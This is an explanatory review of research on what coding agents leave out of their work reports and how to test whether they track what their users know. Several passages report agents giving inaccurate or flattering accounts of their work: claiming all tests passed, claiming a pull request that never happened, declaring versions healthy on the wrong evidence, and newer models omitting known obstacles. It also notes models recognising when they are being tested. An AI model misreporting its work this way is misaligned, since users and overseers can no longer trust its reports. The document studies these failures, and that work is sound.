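A fact that makes no difference to what the user does next may not belong in the report. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* tests this with a language model in the role of supervisor, which writes the next instruction to the agent under three conditions. With the developer's report, they would look like this:

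- *Report only*: the supervisor reads that the move is complete.
- *Missing fact restored*: it also reads that the alert is off.
- *Known fact repeated*: it also reads a fact that it could already get from the report, such as the move being complete.

The last condition serves as a control, because almost any addition to a prompt can change what a language model writes. Across 284 comparisons, the instruction differed from the report-only version in 71.8% of cases when the researchers restored a missing fact, and in 52.5% when they repeated a known one. Only the difference, about 19 points, can be attributed to new information.

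Even those 19 points are hard to interpret. The supervisor wrote only one instruction per condition, so nobody knows how often it would have decided differently on a second attempt with the same report. When the researchers checked seven of the instructions by hand, only one explicitly addressed the restored fact. They also had agents continue the tasks under informed and control instructions. The informed instructions led to better results in four of 14 comparisons, and the control instructions in none. This is promising, but there were too few cases to rule out chance, many of the tasks were already solved, and no human supervisor took part.

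### Longer reports and better ones

An obvious remedy is for agents to write more. In a further experiment on 30 tasks, the researchers kept the original reports and added various summaries. They then scored the facts that a reader couldn't have worked out from the original reports:

| Added to the original reports | Score on missing facts | Length compared with an ordinary summary |
|---|---|---|
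| Nothing | 1.7% | not applicable |
| Ordinary summary | 3.1% | 1.0 |
| Summary with fixed headings | 28.1% | 2.0 |
| Summary aimed at facts that often go missing | 60.2% | 3.6 |
| The same, limited to the length of an ordinary summary | 11.0% | 0.9 |

The ordinary summary added almost nothing, presumably because it repeated what was already in the reports. The targeted summary focused on failures, facts, progress and the environment, which together had accounted for most of the missing information in other tasks. It did very well when it was allowed to be long. Under the length limit, it still beat the ordinary summary but lost most of its advantage.

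Reports can also improve without getting longer. When a model rewrote whole reports at roughly their original length, the overall score rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. (These scores come from a different selection of checkpoints than the 52.0% above.) When the model was also told to focus on facts that reports often omit, the score was 75.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model had the full record while rewriting, so the improvement shows how much better a report of that length could be, not what an agent would achieve if asked to try harder.

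None of these scores can show whether a person would miss a fact buried in a long report, because the reader is a language model. It reads every line, and its score in the first table rises with the amount of text, up to a 167,000-character record, but people don't read that thoroughly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which developers relied on summaries and spot checks, and user studies in which people found agents' action logs cumbersome to check. A busy developer might therefore learn less from the targeted summary, which is 3.6 times the usual length, than from the short one.

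### Counting the actions that a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omission more directly, by counting actions. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working with coding agents on their own projects. A language model split each agent's final message into claims, and then rules or a further model call matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Their measure is

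omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions).

Across 5,115 sessions, the reports omitted 90.6% of the agents' actions on average. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims.

The 9% follows almost entirely from how few claims there are relative to actions. If each claim can match only one action, four claims can cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 6.8%. An agent that truthfully writes "I updated all twelve files" would then get credit for only one of the updates.

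Most actions also need no mention. Of the 355,942 actions in the collection, 1,148 were commands that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a folder with everything in it or overwriting a project's shared history. Developers would want to hear about many of these and about hardly any of the times an agent opened a file, yet the omission score counts every action equally. The score can also miss the most important fact. The move switched off the developer's alert without the agent running a command to do so. A report that listed all of the agent's actions would therefore score zero on omission but might still leave her unaware that the alert was off.

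Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured what they call recoverability, but it is much narrower than what CTXGAP measures. A model read the report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running a command, and the researchers compared the list with the log. The average score was 0.20 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong items and missing ones. Length again explains most of this. A reader who correctly inferred seven actions from a session of 59 would score

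2 × 7 / (7 + 59) = 0.21.

Raw omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written. The difference is statistically reliable, but it is so small that the paper's abstract treats omission and these later edits as unrelated. This is little evidence that raw omission measures something harmful. Omissions could still be harmful, because developers can correct only the problems they notice, and they also rewrite code for reasons that have nothing to do with the report.

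Another of their results may matter more to someone returning to a task. Agents often state a plan before they start, and the user will naturally assume that they followed it. In 2,327 sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the sequence of actions in the report with the plan and with the log. When agents had kept to their plans, the reports tended to match the log. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55. Such a report would confirm the user's outdated belief when they most need to know that something changed.

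However, part of this correlation may be built into the measures, because both use the log. A log that fits the plan badly will often fit the report badly too. Controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report hardly changed the result, but it doesn't correct for the measures' shared use of the log.

### Claims that the record does not support

Some of the reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined were wrong. One agent wrote that all tests passed when it had only searched the text of the test files, and another wrote that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge new code) when its log contained no such step. The researchers could not say reliably how common such errors were, because the model that judged whether the log supported a claim agreed with a human coder on only 56% of 99 claims, and most of its errors were in the agents' favour.

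*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, from November 2026, looks at false and unsupported claims in the same collection. The researchers started with 1,221 passages that a larger study of developers' corrections had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They compared each disputed claim with the record and were able to classify 339:

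| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | A plugin should "start normally", after a test that used a stand-in for the real program. It hung when the user tried it. |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | There are 14 pending to-do files. There were ten. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | One component is the cause of silent audio. No test had isolated it. |
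| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The new version is "deployed and healthy". The health result belonged to the old version. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim can belong to several types. In many of these cases, the agent had done real work and had real test results, but it misstated how much those results established or what they were about.

After a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took a median of three more user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. The means were 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes.

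Finding cases through admissions biases the shares in the table, because it includes only errors that somebody noticed and the agent conceded. Overstated success may be so common in the table partly because it is easy to discover. A user who tries a plugin and sees it hang will complain, but someone whose alert is off may notice nothing for weeks. The table also omits another 56 claims because the records were unclear.

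To estimate how common unfaithful reports are, the researchers drew a separate random sample of sessions and annotated 435 reports, whether or not anyone had complained. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%), and three or more in 57. The 37% excludes claims that the annotators could not resolve. The random sample is a better basis for an estimate, but it still covers only developers who chose to publish their sessions, and some abandoned sessions may have left no log.

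They then used this sample to test FaithDetector, a checker that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the report and the record up to that point, identifies the claims that can be checked, and looks for each type of error in the table. Its average F1 over faithful and unfaithful claims was 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.4% when the researchers simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. Working back from the published rates, about 484 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful:

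| | Unfaithful claims missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | about 63 | about 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra with a simple request | about 195 | about 78 |

One author made the annotations and another verified them, and the researchers acknowledge that the annotations may share errors with the detector. Some of the false alarms are also debatable. For example, FaithDetector flagged a claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked that the file existed, although that kind of installation normally creates it.

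A checker of this kind can examine only what an agent has written. If the developer's agent reports only "The move is complete", the checker will find nothing false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* warns that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would favour reports that leave things out. In one of its cases, an agent wrote that it had added a tooltip in seven places but had missed one of them. The best correction names the missed place and keeps the rest of the claim. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but the user would no longer know about the six tooltips it did add.

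### How OpenAI tests for unreported obstacles

OpenAI's system cards for new models include some tests of disclosure. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" among its tests for deceptive interactions with users. An update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026), and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) both include "Blocker Deception" in the same group of tests, where a blocker is an obstacle that stops an agent from doing its work.

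The November card covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to OpenAI's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports this result for two tests and gives a missing file as an example of an obstacle. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

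These results cover only "known" obstacles, which makes them more informative than a count of unmentioned actions, because an agent can't report an obstacle it never noticed. Users would also nearly always want to hear about an obstacle that blocked the work. Mowshowitz also relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test might be expected to report more carefully, which makes the newer model's omissions harder to dismiss.

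OpenAI classes these omissions as deception, but they could have an innocent cause. An agent might leave out the missing file because it wants the work to look finished, because it assumes the user already knows the file is missing, or because it doesn't consider what the user knows. The effect of the added instructions doesn't show which explanation is right, because a rule such as "always report anything that blocked you", like the expert drone pilot's script, requires no estimate of what the user knows. Such a rule would still be a good remedy for unreported obstacles.

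### Changes that nobody asked for

An unseen side effect is a good test of whether an agent tracks what its partner knows, because researchers can establish the partner's knowledge more easily. With most facts, they have to find out whether the user read a certain message or remembered a certain plan. In this case, nobody told the developer about the alert, so she doesn't know about it unless she has looked at the settings since.

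Researchers could create such cases deliberately, for instance with a migration tool that silently switches off an alert. They would need their own record of the change, because CTXGAP draws its facts from what the agent did and saw. An agent that never noticed the change would lose no points for leaving it out. The method also saves a copy of the project's files after each turn, and comparing these copies would reveal changes to the files, but not to an alert in a separate system.

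A matched control would keep the same side effect and change only what the developer knows. Suppose that before her meeting she reads a warning that the move will disable the alert and replies, "Fine, I'll turn it back on tomorrow." Different agents would then produce different pairs of reports:

| How the agent decides what to report | She doesn't know about the alert | She has agreed to it |
|---|---|---|
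| By what she knows | reports that it is off | can leave it out |
| By a rule to list every changed setting | reports that it is off | reports that it is off |
| By what she asked for | leaves it out | leaves it out |

A short reminder in the right-hand column would do little harm, so researchers shouldn't treat it as a serious error. But forty such reminders would make the changes she needs to hear about hard to find.

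When an agent's report to the uninformed developer doesn't mention that the alert was off, the agent may not have noticed, may have assumed that she knew, or may have realised that she didn't and still not told her. The report is identical in all three cases, so researchers would have to question the agent before it writes one. CTXGAP came close to this by copying the agents' sessions and questioning the copies, but it asked only about the task, and 93.6% of the answers were correct. Neither CTXGAP nor the other studies of reports asked an agent which facts about the task its user already knew.

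## What happens when a person and an agent work on a task together?

The developer left her agent to move the table by itself, but many people keep working alongside theirs. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, and found that users had changed the project's files themselves in 59.0% of sessions. When the person and the agent both keep making changes, the agent gets more evidence of what its partner believes. It also has more to track, because the task and the partner's beliefs change more often.

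### A kitchen with two cooks

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent that models its partner makes a better teammate. In its version of the video game *Overcooked*, a person and an agent each controlled a chef in the same kitchen and made burgers in real time. A burger added 15 to 25 points to the score, and a missed order or a wrong dish subtracted 10.

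The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. In one version of the agent, the model reviewed the game every 75 time steps and wrote a short description of the person's habits, such as a preference for the most urgent orders. The agent used this description to choose its actions and messages. The other version skipped the review. Everyone played three games with each version, knowing only that there were two kinds of agent.

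The researchers also divided people at random into four groups that differed in who could send messages. People wrote to the agent by clicking buttons for stock phrases, such as a request for a certain ingredient, and the agent could reply in fewer than ten words. Of the 80 people they recruited at a university, 68 provided usable data. The table averages each person's best score with each version:

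| Who could send messages | Agent without theory of mind | Agent with theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

Giving the agent theory of mind made no significant difference to the score. People did agree more strongly with "I feel the agent understands me" after playing with that version, by about a third of a standard deviation. But when the researchers asked what had given them this impression, most people mentioned that the agent complemented their work and didn't repeat it, which an agent could do without knowing much about them.

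The group with two-way messaging had the lowest scores. Players said messages took attention away from cooking, and most of those who could write to the agent sent fewer than one message per game. If people hardly wrote, this group had nearly the same experience as the group in which only the agent could write, so some of the difference in their scores may come from who happened to be in each group.

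### Why a better partner model may not raise the score

Both players could see the whole kitchen, including every order and every move the other made, so the person missed no updates that the agent could have reported. The agent's account described habits rather than knowledge. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an agent whose partner lacks information.

People also adapt to a teammate. Players watched the agent and adjusted their own work, which could make up for an agent's poor model of its partner. A partner that follows fixed rules can't adjust this way. When Zhang and colleagues tested their agent with such a partner beforehand, it averaged 136 points with theory of mind and 115.5 without. They call the improvement significant, but each version played only ten games, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The software pilot in the drone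 crew also did better with simple software partners than with people.

An agent must also be able to use what it infers about its partner. Players noticed obvious strategic errors, such as serving dishes without considering which order was about to expire, and knowing the person's habits would not correct those errors.

Even when a partner does lack information, a better partner model may have only a small effect on the average score. Suppose the developer has missed something important in one task out of ten, and a better partner model leads the agent to tell her in half of those cases. Even if telling her always turns a failure into a success, the success rate rises by only 5 percentage points. An experiment with 68 people would probably not detect that.

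The question is still open, even for the video game *Overcooked*. *DPMT* (2025) describes an agent that estimates its human partner's knowledge of the game, among other things, and reports that these estimates improved real-time collaboration.

### A shared document

In office work, a person and an agent usually each see things that the other doesn't. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) provides a workspace where the two plan a trip, write the related-work section of a research paper, or analyse a table of data. Either can act or write at any time. They share some parts of the workspace, such as the document they are editing, but each also has private parts, such as the window where they search for flights or papers. Both are notified when a shared part changes, but only the one who changes a private part is notified of that change.

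The workspace records what each side had a chance to see. If the agent learns from its own search window that a museum is closed on Monday, the person can't learn this from the workspace until the agent writes it down or tells them. Shao and colleagues didn't ask the agent what its partner knew, but a researcher could ask and check the answer against this record.

In the main study, 99 people completed 150 sessions with an agent based on GPT-4o. They preferred the joint result to the work of an agent acting alone in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections. The researchers then read through the sessions and noted what had gone wrong:

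| Kind of failure | Sessions with real people | Sessions with simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 65% | 80% |
| Situational awareness | 40% | 47% |
| Planning | 39% | 43% |
| Awareness of the tools and their limits | 28% | 13% |
| Adapting to the individual | 16% | 11% |

A session can count in several rows. "Situational awareness" here means the agent's own grasp of the task and the conversation. Typical failures were treating each request as a separate job and asking again for something the user had already supplied. These are mostly errors about *s*, or about what the person has said. The communication failures are closer to the developer's problem, because they include working without telling the user, not saying when a task was finished, and summarising actions badly. An agent might do any of these because it overestimates what its partner has seen, or equally because it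 has no rule requiring it to report.

Working with a simulated user sometimes kept an agent from finishing the task. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet delivered a travel plan in 99% of runs when it worked alone, but in only 68% when it had a partner. The rate with a partner rose to 94% when the agent first had to decide whether to act, write or wait, although this step didn't help the other three models deliver more plans. Real people always ended up with a result because they made sure the task got done. Counting finished tasks can therefore hide an agent's failures when its partner is willing to do the extra work.

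### A phone that only the customer can touch

In those tasks, either side could edit the shared document. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives each side control of different things. The agent is a phone company's support assistant, helping a customer whose phone has stopped working properly. The agent can change the customer's account, for instance by enabling roaming, but only the customer can look at the phone or change its settings. A language model plays the customer and has 30 tools for operating a simulated phone.

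Here the agent can't see the customer's phone and learns about it only from what the customer reports, so it has to remember what they have checked, changed and not yet looked at. Suppose the customer has switched airplane mode off, but the agent loses track and asks them to toggle it again. The phone goes back into airplane mode, and the agent wrongly believes that airplane mode is off.

The researchers also had the agent operate the phone without a customer, to find out how much of the difficulty came from working with one. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the 114 tasks with a customer, 18 percentage points less than it solved alone. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42% with a customer, 25 points less than alone.

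Some of this drop has other causes. When the agent worked alone, it received a ticket that summarised the problem and stated what would count as a solution. It also had no customer to make mistakes. In 3 of the 50 conversations that the researchers checked, the simulated customer made an error that prevented success. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explicitly model the gap between expert and novice, in which the expert has to understand how the customer thinks the phone works. They did give some customers a personality, and agents tended to do worse with a retired librarian who finds technical terms baffling than with a more confident office administrator.

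By late 2026, the test had become easy for the best models. In *XYEval* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97.4% of the phone tasks, so sharing control with the customer can lower its score on them by at most 2.6 points. *J-tau* (2026) reports 98.2% for the open model GLM-5.2 on a Japanese version.

*XYEval* also had the simulated customer offer misleading suggestions. On the phone tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell only to 94.7%, but the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 92.1% to 65.8%. On a set of airline tasks, where the customer has no device to check, all five models' scores dropped sharply, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 84% to 44%.

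The scores also depend on who plays the customer. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), replacing only the simulated customer changed one agent's score on a set of retail tasks by 23.7 points. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compared six simulated users with people in 351 real sessions and gave the one from *τ²-Bench* 59 out of 100 for realism, while the best scored 70. One flaw it illustrates is that simulated users can give the agent too much technical help, which real customers with a broken phone are less likely to do.

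### Edits that conflict with the task

A person working with a coding agent can edit the same files, often without telling the agent. Many tests of coding agents leave out these edits. In *SWE-Together* (2026), for instance, the simulated user can send messages but can't edit files. Tan and colleagues built SWE-Touch to test what happens when the user does edit them.

The agent has to fix a real bug in an open-source project. When it reaches the relevant code, an edit averaging about seven lines appears there, and the user says in a message that they have dealt with this part. The user believes the edit is right, but it conflicts with the fix. The program tries to apply the edit up to three times, with a firmer message each time.

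Another coding agent writes these edits. The researchers test each one against the project's own tests, using a known correct fix:

1. With only the user's edit, the tests must fail, so that the agent can't succeed by accepting it.
2. With only the correct fix, they must pass.
3. With both, they must fail, so that the agent can't succeed by ignoring the edit and adding the fix.

Of the 200 tasks, 150 have an edit that meets all three conditions. In another 42, the correct fix can no longer be applied automatically after the edit, so the researchers couldn't check the third condition. They found no suitable edit for the remaining eight, so in those tasks the user only sends messages.

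Across nine models, the conflicting edits lowered the success rate by 7.7 points on average. These are five of the nine:

| | Working alone | With conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

The two best models lost so little that chance could explain it, while MiniMax M2.7 fell from third place to eighth. On 25 much longer tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, however, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10 points and GPT-5.5 lost 8. With two runs per task, those drops amount to only about five and four more failed runs, so they are weak evidence that long tasks are harder for these models.

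Scores seem to fall because the user's edit conflicts with the task, not because of the interruption itself. Seven of the models lost an average of 0.1 points when the edit was helpful but incomplete, compared with 7.2 when it conflicted with the task. Messages without an edit also made little difference. When the conflicting edit appeared without a message, all four models tested did worse, by between 1 and 9.5 points.

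The researchers then examined 526 runs in which a model failed a task that it had solved when working alone. They sorted these runs into seven types:

| What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent kept the user's conflicting code | 63.3% |
| It replaced that code with another wrong version | 13.9% |
| It corrected only part of the connected code | 11.6% |
| It worked on code that was unrelated to the problem | 5.5% |
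| Poor testing, another defect, or an unclear cause | 5.7% |

In one task, the web framework Django was saving a change to the wrong database. The user's edit made the code stop early for every database except the default one. GLM 5.1 found the original fault and corrected the line that saves the change, but it left the user's edit in place, so the corrected line never ran for the databases that needed it.

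The 63.3% doesn't show whether agents overlooked the conflicting code or noticed it and deferred to a user who insisted that it was right.

### What an edit reveals about the person

An edit is also evidence of what its author believes. In the Django task, the user added a comment saying that only the main record needed renaming because the other databases would be filled in later. An agent that read the comment would have known what to explain. An agent that overlooks an edit is therefore wrong about what the files contain and misses evidence of what its partner believes.

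Suppose the developer's agent thinks it equally likely that she has or hasn't heard about the new table. It then finds that she has just changed a script to read from the old one. If a developer who hadn't heard would make such a change 30% of the time, and one who had heard would do so 2% of the time, the probability that she hasn't heard rises to

(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 94%.

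An agent that never looks at the script stays at 50%. If an agent silently changes the script back, the data will be right, but she will still believe that the old table is live and may make the same mistake elsewhere.

In one unusual case, Claude Opus 4.8 lost this kind of evidence because it mistook the user's messages for a *prompt injection*, text that someone plants to hijack a language model. It apparently did so because the messages arrived with the output of a command. It ignored them and wrote the correct fix, but it never removed the user's code, and three copies of the user's edit stayed in the file and undid the fix. The agent was right not to trust the messages, but it should have checked whether the changes they described had been made.

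The program that writes the edits also records the mistaken belief behind each one, so Tan and colleagues could have asked each agent what the user believed and scored the answer. Instead, they measured only whether the fix worked. The simulated user's messages would be a less reliable guide to that belief than the edits. For example, in one run with GPT-5.5, the simulated user defended an edit twice, then said in its third message that the agent had made it and that it was redundant.

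### What developers correct

Real users are at least consistent about whose edit is whose, and their complaints show where working together goes wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions that developers had made public, including those in SWE-chat. They looked for *misalignment*, which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible because the developer corrects the agent or objects. A language model found 16,118 such episodes, and when two experts checked 200 of them, 93% were genuine. The episodes fall into seven forms:

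| Form | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated rule | 38.3% | turning a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misreading what the developer wants | 27.0% | building endless scrolling instead of numbered pages |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.6% | saying that an upload succeeded when it had failed |
| Faulty code | 17.8% | breaking a feature that used to work |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.6% | blaming a cache for an error in one file |
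| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.2% | treating a question as permission to change code |
| Malformed commands | 2.9% | using the wrong file path |

An episode can have more than one form. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust, and the agent did not damage the project. In the few episodes where a resolution is visible, it nearly always came after the developer objected.

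Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of breakdowns per user message fell, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. That share can grow even if agents misreport less often. For example, if breakdowns fell from 10 to 6 per hundred messages while the share involving false reports rose from 20% to 30%, false reports would fall from 2 to 1.8 per hundred messages.

Even the growth in false reports' share of episodes is uncertain. When Tang and colleagues analyzed code-editor and command-line agents separately, the increase was not statistically significant for either. False reports made up a larger share of episodes on the command line, and command-line sessions became more common over the period, so that shift may account for part of the trend.

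The seven forms don't include a wrong estimate of what the developer knew, though some episodes may involve one. In 44% of the cases where the agent misread what the developer wanted, the request left out something important. Developers may leave things out because they think the agent already knows them, or because they don't know them themselves. An agent should respond differently in each case, but the short request looks the same in the log.

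The study relies on developers' complaints, so it misses errors that nobody notices. Fewer corrections could mean that agents have improved or that developers check less of the agents' work. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see problems developers work around silently, and that changes in the models and in how people use them make the trends harder to interpret.

### Watching developers at work

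In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft employees using Cursor Agent, a coding agent built into an editor, on 33 open problems in projects they had contributed to before. The developers resolved about half of the problems. Those who worked through a problem in small steps did better than those who handed it over in one request. Those who actively worked with the agent and refined its output also did better. The developers had trouble trusting the agent's answers and sharing debugging and testing with it.

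The developers chose their own problems and methods, so the small-step approach may not have caused the better results. The sessions lasted about an hour, and the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now well out of date. Kumar and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample.

Their method is more useful than their success rates for studying partner models. They recorded the screen, asked developers to think aloud, and noted what information each one gave the agent and requested from it. A remark such as "it hasn't touched the old table yet" would reveal a false belief that the developer never typed into the chat. But people can't mention what they are unaware of, so thinking aloud would reveal her outdated belief about the table more readily than her ignorance of the dead alert.

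Records of what people do outside the chat can help with this. *Kolab* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, captures the whole workflow, including what people do with an agent's contributions elsewhere. Such a record could show whether the developer opened the alert settings after the move, but not what she noticed there.

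## How should a test over a long task be built and scored?

To find out what the developer has noticed, somebody has to ask her. The test described here does this, and it also asks her agent what she will say. It is an illustration, assembled from parts that researchers have published separately, and the results for its agents are invented. It has four steps:

1. Keep a ledger of facts about the task. For each fact, record its true state, what the developer saw of it, and what she says when asked.
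2. Arrange a missed update, a stale belief and an unseen side effect, each with a *matched control* in which she already knows the fact.
3. Pause the task, ask her about the facts, and ask the agent what she will answer.
4. Watch whether the agent tells her what she lacks without a prompt.

### A ledger of facts

When the developer comes out of her meeting, the ledger might look like this:

| Fact | True state | What she saw of it | What she says |
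|---|---|---|---|
| Live table | new | nothing | old |
| Export time | four | nothing (a post in a channel she hasn't opened) | noon |
| Email alert | off | nothing | on |
| Deletion of the old table | Friday | a calendar notice that she opened | Friday |

Researchers should fill in the true states from their own record of the task, since the agent's log may not include the dead alert.

The last two columns need to be separate because people don't take in everything they see. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) had 62 people spend about 22 minutes writing an announcement or a post for a flatmate with a chatbot's help. In a quiz immediately afterwards on what their own text said, they got 306 of 1,187 questions wrong. Each question had four options, so some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. If people who didn't know an answer picked at random, the participants recognised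 only about 66% of the facts.

Programmers also miss things in work they have approved. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who used a coding agent understood the resulting code less well than people who used a chatbot. Those who reviewed the agent's changes file by file did better than those who accepted them automatically, but didn't reach the chatbot users' average. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), none of four engineers could say how many functions the agent's script contained, although an engineer may not need to know that.

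The developer may also know things that the record doesn't show, so her own answer should determine whether she counts as informed. The record of what she saw is still useful because it is the kind of evidence her agent has.

An agent might also learn something about what a developer knows from how she handles a text. Mei and colleagues trained a program to predict people's quiz answers from their mouse and keyboard activity. Given one fact that a person recognised and one that they missed, the program ranked the recognised one higher about 81% of the time. Signs that someone had returned to a passage or revised it were particularly informative. However, these people were writing a document, and a developer who only reads an agent's messages produces much less mouse and keyboard activity.

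### Three events and their controls

Each event comes in two versions, which differ only in what the developer knows:

| Event | She lacks the fact | She has the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Missed update | The new export time is in a channel she doesn't open | She opens the post and replies that four o'clock is fine |
| Stale belief | The live table switches during her meeting | A colleague messages her about the switch, and she answers |
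| Unseen side effect | The move silently turns off the alert | Before the meeting, she reads a warning about the alert and accepts it |

The researchers should decide at random which version each developer gets, much as the ASIST researchers controlled their players' training.

The agent must be able to find some evidence of which version it is in, such as a read receipt or a reply. Otherwise, the test would measure luck. But the evidence shouldn't always take the same form. If the developer replied in every control and never in the other cases, an agent could pass by searching for her name. So in some of the non-control cases she should reply to a different message in the same channel, and in some controls the only evidence should be a colleague's remark that he has told her.

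### Asking both partners at once

The closest precedent for the third step is *MindCraft*, the study of pairs building things together in Minecraft. Bara and colleagues paused the game every 75 seconds and asked the players paired questions. For example, one player would say whether they knew how to make yellow wool, and the other would say whether their partner knew.

Over 100 games, players' answers about whether someone had already made a certain material matched around 80% of the time throughout. Their answers about what the partner was currently making matched about 12% of the time at the start and over 60% by the end. Bara and colleagues point out that players can see finished materials but have to infer what a partner intends. A test of an agent's model of its partner therefore needs questions that the agent can't answer by looking at the shared workspace.

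The developer would find a pause every 75 seconds intolerable and would soon learn to expect it. Two or three pauses in an afternoon would be enough. As in SAGAT, they should come without warning, and her screen should go blank before she answers.

The agent has to forecast its human partner's answers before it sees them. The researchers should ask a copy of the agent's session for the forecast, as *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* did with questions about the task, so that the working agent isn't reminded to think about what she knows. They should also ask the copy what it believes about each fact, since the agent may forecast her mistake correctly only because it shares it.

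### Scoring the estimates

The agent should give probabilities, because "she has probably missed it" and "she has certainly missed it" call for different behaviour. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>)².

Here *n* is the number of forecasts and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the agent gives to a particular answer. *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the developer gives that answer and 0 if she doesn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

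The score needs something to compare with, so the researchers also calculate it for two simple rivals. One assumes that she knows everything the agent knows. The other assumes that she knows only what is in her chat with the agent. The last three columns show squared errors:

| Forecast | Agent's probability | Does she say so? | Agent | "She knows all I know" | "She knows only what is in our chat" |
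|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She will say the new table is live | 20% | no | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| She will say the export runs at four | 60% | no | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| She will say the old table goes on Friday | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score | | | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The agent's worst forecast is about the export time, because it assumed she had probably read a post in her channel. The chat-only rival gets the first two facts right but doesn't account for the calendar notice. If the ledger had no facts that she learned outside the chat, this rival would have scored a perfect zero and beaten the agent, so the ledger needs several such facts.

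The rivals look especially bad because they always predict 0% or 100%, and squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A fairer comparison would replace those predictions with 10% and 90%. Their scores would then improve to 0.54 and 0.28, which is still worse than the agent's.

Another useful comparison comes from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests models' forecasts of real events. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. The paper also uses a *skill score*, which measures improvement over a forecaster who always gives the average rate. The same idea works with the stronger of the two rivals:

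skill = 1 − (agent's score ÷ rival's score) = 1 − (0.137 ÷ 0.333) = 0.59.

A skill of 1 is perfect, and a negative skill means that the agent did worse than the rival. The agent should also beat the average rate. It might have learned that most developers miss dead alerts, which is knowledge about developers in general, not about this one. Half of the test cases are controls, so such general knowledge doesn't help much.

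The Brier score also gives the agent no reason to exaggerate. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the developer knows the export time. Its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if it says 70%, and 0.3 if it says 100%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) explains that the expected score is best only when a model reports what it believes. It also treats a refusal to answer as a guess, because leaving refusals out would raise the scores of models that refuse the hard questions. Similarly, an agent that declined to forecast what the developer knew could get the score for a forecast of 50%.

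### Does the agent speak up?

An agent may forecast well without acting on its forecasts, so the fourth step is to check its messages. A message counts as telling her only if it gives her the fact before she acts on her mistake and in a form she can use. "Alerting configuration updated" wouldn't count.

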